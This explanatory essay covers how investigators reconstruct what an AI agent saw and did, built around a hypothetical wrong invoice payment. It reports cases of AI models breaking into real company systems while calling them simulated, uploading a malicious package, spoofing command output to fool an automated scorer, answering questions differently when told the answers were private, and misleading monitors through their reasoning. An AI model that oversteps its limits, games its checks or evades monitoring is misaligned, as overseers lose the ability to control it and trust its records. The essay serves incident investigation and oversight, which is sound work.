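Even the text an agent saw can be hard to assemble. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the instructions in a test may be divided among the benchmark, the agent's code and the model's provider. It advises deciding on the question before reading the logs, because the question determines how much proof is needed. Someone looking for rare, obvious disasters can check each flagged case by hand and should worry mainly about missing one. The invoice investigator already knows what went wrong and needs to explain it, so the main danger is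 accepting a wrong explanation.

### Finding the faulty step by reading

Reading a transcript is a poor way to find where a run went wrong. The Who&When benchmark contains logs of tasks that groups of agents failed, and human annotators marked the step that caused each failure. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of the first three methods tested on it found the right step in 14.2% of cases. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) did better by having a model propose a cause and a correction, then predict whether the task would have succeeded with that correction. This method found the right step in 47% of the automatically generated cases and 29% of the harder, hand-built ones. Newer models may well beat those 2025 results.

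In the benchmark, people's judgements count as the correct answers, so it doesn't measure how accurate people are. People can be misled. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but withdrew that diagnosis two months later.

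In the invoice case, the payment call clearly contains the wrong account, but the step that caused the error may have been the deletion of a draft, which the transcript doesn't show. If so, a method that must choose among the logged steps will pick the wrong one, however well it analyzes them.

### What investigators had in 2026

The major investigations published in 2026 by Anthropic, OpenAI, and METR with Redwood show how investigators work when most of the evidence is text, and how misleading that text can be. None of them involved soft inputs or stale KV caches.

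Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, drew on the most complete evidence. The company had the transcripts, the models' written reasoning and the models themselves. The July search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set that also had internet access and included a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

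Anthropic also tested what Claude Mythos 5 had written during a run in which it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Separate copies of the model were each shown a single tool result from the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but the earlier part of the run biased its interpretation.

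Anthropic then edited the transcript and reran the model from that point. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but did not change its actions. When the transcript stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

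Reruns also showed that a single run can be unrepresentative. Another model had recognised that its target was a real company and stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. An investigator with only the original transcript would have thought the model much more cautious than it was.

The models' answers to questions about their actions were less reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when told the answer was private. The rate also rose from near zero to about 40% after the server compacted the conversation a second time.

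Questioning the model has a further problem when an input is missing from the record. Anthropic asked its questions by cutting the transcript off at a chosen point, adding a message and running the model on the result. If the firm did this with the invoice agent, the rerun would not contain the stale cache, so the model would be explaining a payment without having seen what caused it.

METR and Redwood had a different problem, because some of the agents had falsified their own records. To make their solutions look honest to an automated scorer, these agents found a way to appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such substitutions. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler substitutions.

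The method let the agents see only output that was also in the transcript. The transcript could therefore contain everything the model had read and still be wrong about what the agent had done, so the investigator of the invoice agent should compare the logged payment call with the bank's record.

The transcripts were also too long for people to read. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. An investigator who uses a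 model to read logs should therefore run it both with and without the agent's explanations.

Outsiders may have much less evidence. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects traces that AI agents have left on public websites, and in two of its five reports the model and its operator are unknown. The investigators can describe what an agent did, but they have nothing to replay.

### Reading a recovered cache

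If someone saved the session's cache, the investigator can recover ordinary text from it. In a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, the value stored for a token in the first layer depends only on that token's embedding. The investigator can compute this value for all 128,256 tokens, store the results in a table of about 260 MB, and look up each cached value there. Every ordinary token should match its own entry, apart from small rounding differences. If the rejected draft is still in the cache, the recovered text will include its words and the account number, even though nobody knew to look for them.

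The investigator should then recompute the whole cache from the recovered tokens and compare every layer. If the first layer matches but later ones don't, the cause could be an adapter, a steering vector, a server bug or tampering.

Auditors can also recover text without the first layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, two different texts almost never give a language model exactly the same internal state. The researchers ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no match. Their algorithm recovered the exact text by working through the positions in order and finding the token that reproduces each saved state.

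That result doesn't carry over to soft inputs. The proof covers token sequences, of which there are finitely many at any given length, but a soft input can be any vector in a continuous range. The first layer of Llama-3.1-8B stores 2,048 numbers per position, computed from an input vector of 4,096 numbers, so many different vectors would produce the same entries in that layer. Later layers add information, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they identify the vector. The table lookup is still useful, because an entry that matches no token shows that something other than ordinary text was at that position.

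Recovering the vector also doesn't reveal what it means, and nearest-token rounding could print a misleading word. The simplest test is to put the vector back into the replay. If the agent then pays 9023, the vector could have caused the payment, but the investigator would still have to show that the server had loaded it that morning.

### Descriptions of internal states

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that tries to put a model's internal state into words by writing a paragraph about its activations at a given point. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually come before a given word, found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated,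 compared with 8.2% in a control.

Nobody has an independent record of the model's state to check the descriptions against, so neither percentage is an error rate. Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can make things up, and it treats these results as weak evidence. In one search for signs that the model was making excuses, Anthropic counted a response only if the signs appeared in at least three of five descriptions. This rule removes some random errors, but it wouldn't remove a mistake that the autoencoder makes every time.

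These tools also need the original activations, because activations recomputed from the transcript will not reflect the hidden input. Answers to follow-up questions have the same problem. Even with the original activations, a description might mention "a payment to a different supplier" but miss a digit. In Kongsomjit and colleagues' work, written descriptions of soft prompts lost about two-thirds of the prompts' performance.

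A model can sometimes notice a vector that someone has added to its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added vectors representing single concepts and asked Claude models whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best at this, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings, so a model's report that it noticed nothing is almost no evidence that nothing was added. Lindsey chose strong, recognisable concepts, and a soft input trained to change one account number might be harder to notice.

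### Five explanations for 9023

Suppose the firm runs its own model, and after nineteen days the investigator has the text transcript, the merchant's original email, the approval records, the bank statement and the model files now on the server. Nobody kept the cache, token IDs, random seed or full requests. Five explanations are worth testing:

| Explanation | Replay of the logged text with the published weights | What should bring 9023 back | Evidence outside the transcript |
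|---|---|---|---|
| Text injection that the logger removed | 4471 | The original text with every character intact | The planted text in its source |
| Stale cache | 4471 | The rejected draft put back into the prompt | The draft, and a session left open after its rejection |
| Soft input | 4471 | The original vector | A server setting that allows vectors, or a saved request |
| Changed weights or adapter | 4471 | The files that were loaded that day | A changed hash, or similar errors in other payments |
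| Chance | 4471 nearly always | The original random seed | None |

All five explanations predict 4471 in the first replay, so that result doesn't distinguish between them. But it is evidence that the logged text and the published weights aren't the whole explanation. If planted text had survived in the log, the replay would probably have favoured 9023.

To check for text injection, the investigator prints the numeric code of every character in the merchant's email and finds nothing unusual. Replaying the original email still gives 4471. This makes the invoice an unlikely source, but the agent also read two supplier websites that morning. Their contents may have changed since, so planted text from one of them remains possible.

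**Changed weights.** The weight files on the server match the publisher's hashes, but the firm restarted the server twice, and someone could have restored the original files before either restart. The investigator replays the day's other payments and finds no unusual mismatches, which is evidence against a change that affected the agent generally. This test would not detect an adapter trained to act only on this merchant's invoices.

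**Chance.** The published model gives the first three digits of the wrong account a probability of 0.0001. After those digits, it treats the other seven as almost random, which gives them a probability of about one in ten million. The chance of writing the whole number is then

0.0001 × 0.0000001 = 10⁻¹¹

At 960 payments a day, an accident like this would happen about once in 285,000 years. Chance could explain a wrong digit or a choice between two numbers the model already had, but it doesn't explain how the model produced this number.

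**Stale cache.** The approval system contains a draft payment to 9023 that a clerk rejected two minutes before the wrong payment. When the investigator adds the draft to the prompt, the model writes 9023 with probability 0.6. When the investigator changes the account number in the draft, the model writes the new number. Even if only one payment in 10,000 followed a draft left in the cache, a stale cache would produce this payment about six million times as often as chance.

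The firm's stored start-up command doesn't allow clients to send vectors as soft input, but an administrator could have started the server with a different command, and nobody saved the one that was running. No replay can rule out soft input as the explanation, because someone with access could have trained a vector to produce the payment.

The draft makes an unrelated soft input implausible, because two independent sources would have had to contain the same ten-digit number. A soft input or a temporary adapter remains plausible if the same person was behind both it and the draft. That person might have submitted the draft first, then tampered with the server when the clerk rejected it.

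The investigator also can't tell whether the draft stayed in the cache or in the prompt. The harness might have deleted it from the log but kept sending it to the model. As in Zhang and Yang's test, the replay would come out the same either way. The repair depends on which happened, because clearing the cache after each rejection wouldn't help if the harness then sent the draft again. If the firm hasn't changed its software since the incident, it can find out by running the software with a harmless test draft, rejecting the draft and capturing the next request.

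The report to the finance director should state the confidence in each finding separately. The bank record shows that the agent's payment went to 9023. The investigator can be highly confident that the number came from the rejected draft or from someone connected with it. The most likely cause is a draft left in the model's input by mistake, because this requires only a known kind of fault and reproduces the payment. Deliberate tampering by someone with server access is less likely, but the surviving evidence doesn't rule it out. The firm should find out who submitted the draft and who could have changed the server that morning before closing the case as a software fault.
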